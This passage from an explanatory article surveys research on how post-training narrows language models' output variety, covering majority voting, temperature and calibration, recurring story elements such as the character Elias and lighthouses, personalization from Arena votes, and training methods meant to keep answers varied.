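Losing variety among correct answers limits one way to improve a model's accuracy, which is to ask it the same question 16 times and take the most common answer. On the grade-school problems, this raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points but Think's by only 0.4, partly because Think had little room to improve and partly because its answers were nearly all alike. On TruthfulQA, it made every model less accurate, because the models' answers tended to repeat the same misconception.

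Stories have no correct answer, so there is no similar way to separate errors from variety. For each request, the base model's 16 stories amounted to about 6.9 effectively different ones, and the final versions' to about 2.6. An AI judge preferred the final versions' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, but it compared single stories, so repetition across stories didn't count against the final versions.

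### Too uniform, too varied or badly calibrated

Training sometimes leaves a model more varied than people. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* divides a model's collision probability, the chance that two of its answers match, by the human one. A ratio of 2 means that the model offers half as many effective choices as people do. Before further training, three of four small chatbots were too uniform on survey questions, with ratios of 1.6 to 2.9. On programming problems the ratios ran from 0.74 to 1.64, so at least one chatbot was more varied than human programmers. After supervised fine-tuning on enough human answers, both high and low ratios moved close to 1.

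That seems to conflict with *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (Springer, Advani and colleagues, 2026), which found that more fine-tuning examples made stories less varied. It also found that larger models told more varied stories than smaller ones before fine-tuning, but less varied ones afterward. Both results make sense if fine-tuning mainly copies the variety of its data. A model trained on thousands of survey answers from real people would then vary as people do, while one trained on a narrow collection of model answers would become narrow, especially if it was large.

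Raising a model's temperature setting makes it choose less likely words more often, but doesn't restore the variety. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues tested 14 models and explain why in *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026). At each step, a model puts most of its probability on a few good next words. The other good words are scattered among many unlikely words that would spoil the sentence. A higher temperature shifts probability to less likely words, but much of it goes to the bad ones. A cutoff that excludes the bad words also excludes many good ones.

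Small losses add up over a long answer. If a cutoff discards a tenth of the good continuations at each of 20 steps, only about 12% of the possible answers remain. Banayeeanzade and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is calibration, meaning how well the model's probabilities separate good words from bad ones and spread over the good ones. For example, GPT-5.5 kept answering "Valparaíso, Chile" when they asked for a random city. Their finding doesn't show whether preference training, example answers or something else caused the problem.

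### Elias and the lighthouse

Different companies' chatbots also resemble one another. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, collected 20,000 stories from small models by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute, using plain requests such as "Write a story". At least one of the same 11 words appeared in 88.3% of the stories. Just over half mentioned a lighthouse, and more than a quarter had a character called Elias. Claude Haiku 4.5 titled 56% of its stories "The Lighthouse Keeper's Secret".

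"Elias" was about 900 times as common in the models' stories as in a collection of 2,700 recent novels. The 11 words were also uncommon in the Olmo 3 training data, where fewer than 4% of the stories used after the base stage contained any of them. The share was 3% among example answers, 8% among the preferred answers in the DPO data and 11% in the reinforcement-learning data.

Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred story in each DPO pair, so those percentages don't show that raters liked lighthouses. The rejected stories may have had just as many. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that training teaches models to avoid copyrighted characters and adult content, which fill many of the other stories, leaving the lighthouse keeper. If so, a preference for inoffensive stories would have produced uniform ones. They have not tested the idea, and models may also resemble one another because their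 makers use the same public data.

*Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (November 2026) extends the evidence on names to 20 models and four languages. Elara, Elias and Leo were among the five most common names in all four languages. In French, Leo accounted for 16.6% of the models' characters but only 0.7% of births. Most other favorites differed by language and model, so the companies' chatbots are only partly alike in the names they choose.

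Telling a model to avoid clichéd names didn't help. Forbidding the 20 names it used most reduced repetition, but the model began to repeat others, such as Hemlock. The names also became less natural, as the share of English characters with a name found in official records fell from 52% to 20%.

A more elaborate method worked better. The model writes the story with blanks for the names and proposes five sets of names, and a program rejects any set that includes an overused one. This cut the chance that two characters shared a name from 7.3% to 0.4%, while 44% of the English names still appeared in official records. The method used 3.3 times as many tokens. Three readers, including one of the study's authors, compared a small number of stories and showed no clear preference for either version. Changing the names doesn't change the plots or stock characters such as the lighthouse keeper.

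### What a personal answer is worth

Uniform answers do users little harm if everyone wants the same thing. Fradkin, Si and Zervas fitted a statistical model to about 115,000 Arena votes from 2024 and 2025 to estimate how much tastes differ (*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, 2026). They then asked how often users would prefer an answer picked from ten chatbots over the answer from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best single choice for the average user.

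| How the program picks the answer | Predicted win rate |
|---|---|
| By the request alone | 54% |
| By the user's tastes alone | 55% |
| By both | 65% |

With information about both the request and the user, no chatbot supplied more than 29% of the chosen answers. The chosen chatbots averaged 63 on benchmarks, against 70 for Gemini, so a ranking by ability would have missed much of what users valued. A site could learn part of a user's taste from votes. In a simulation, 40 votes closed 58% of the gap between picking by the request alone and picking by both.

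Choosing among ten finished answers is expensive, and choosing the chatbot in advance won at most 54% of the time. Describing the user's tastes to Gemini in the request was simpler. On a set of 100 requests, it won 68% of the time, compared with 65% for picking among the ten chatbots' answers. Users' feelings about links accounted for 42% of the gain from describing their tastes. Doing both, with six of the chatbots, won 77%. These win rates are predictions, since nobody voted on the chosen answers.

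If the estimates are roughly right, a chatbot that knows its users' different tastes can serve them better than one with a single default style. But personalization doesn't stop a chatbot from repeating itself to the same user. Someone who likes short, dry answers would get them every day, and the stories they read might still be about Elias.

### Training for variety

*Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) describes several methods that change the training data or the reward so that a model's answers stay more varied. Diverse Preference Optimization trains on answers that are good and rare. Spectrum Tuning uses many valid answers to the same request, and Creative Preference Optimization rewards novelty and surprise along with usefulness. All of these methods need a way to distinguish original answers from merely odd ones.

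A narrower method trains a model to stop using particular overused words and phrases. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, it suppresses about 90% of them with less than a 1% loss of quality, but new favorite names replace the old ones, as they do when a user forbids certain names in a request.

Springer and colleagues change how the base model itself is trained. As it learns to predict text, they attach a short description to each document, with details such as its topic and the people in it. In later training, the model learns how to write a good answer from a description but doesn't relearn which descriptions are likely. When someone asks for a story, the model first picks a description, based on what it learned in its original training, and then writes the story. Models trained this way lost about a sixth as much variety as ordinary ones and offered a better trade-off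 between variety and quality. But a company has to add the descriptions while it trains the base model, so it can't use the method to repair a finished chatbot.

Karouzos and colleagues tested versions of Olmo 3 that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, skipping the usual training on example answers and DPO. These versions kept the most variety, 93% of the base model's, but had the lowest quality. They solved only 50% to 61% of the grade-school math problems on the first try, compared with 93% for Olmo 3 Think, and an AI judge rated their stories no higher than the base model's.
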